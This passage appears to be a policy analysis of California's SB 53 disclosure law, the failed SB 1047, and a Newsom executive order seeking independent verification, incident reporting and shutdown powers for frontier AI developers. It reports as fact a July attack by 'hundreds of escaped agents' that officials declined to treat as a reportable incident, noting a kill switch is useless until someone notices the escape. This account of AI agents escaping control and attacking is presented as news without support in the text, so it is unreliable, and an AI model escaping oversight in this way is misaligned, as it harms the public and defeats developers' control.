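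The public learned of the break-in from the companies' own announcements. Cal OES had not yet published its first annual summary of incidents, so the summary can't have influenced the September debate either. Officials may have learned something useful from the confidential summaries of internal use, but outsiders can't tell whether those had any effect.

SB 53 still made a difference, though the state learned more clearly from a gap in the law than from anything companies disclosed under it. Because the law defined a reportable incident, officials had to explain publicly why an attack by hundreds of escaped agents didn't qualify. That exposed a specific fault, and Newsom asked for a way to fix it in the fourth item of his order. Singer and colleagues now also say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

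Defenders of disclosure can fairly say that the law had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom signed the order. Later reports may reveal dangers that are not yet public. But legislators would learn more from those reports if they had kept the original incident definitions.

The prediction that disclosure laws would become the upper limit on regulation has so far failed in California, where officials now recommend rules that go further than SB 1047. The prediction that they would delay stronger rules has held up better. More than two years after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, California law still doesn't require any frontier developer to have an independent audit or a working shutdown plan. Earlier rules might not have prevented the July attack, since a kill switch is useless until somebody notices that the agents have escaped. It is also impossible to show that SB 53 caused the delay,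 because Newsom might have vetoed a stronger bill again in 2025.

The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to "move quickly with the Legislature" on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Bullock says the recommendations leave legislators to decide who chooses and pays the verification organisations. Companies that accept verification in principle could therefore still try to choose their own verifiers.
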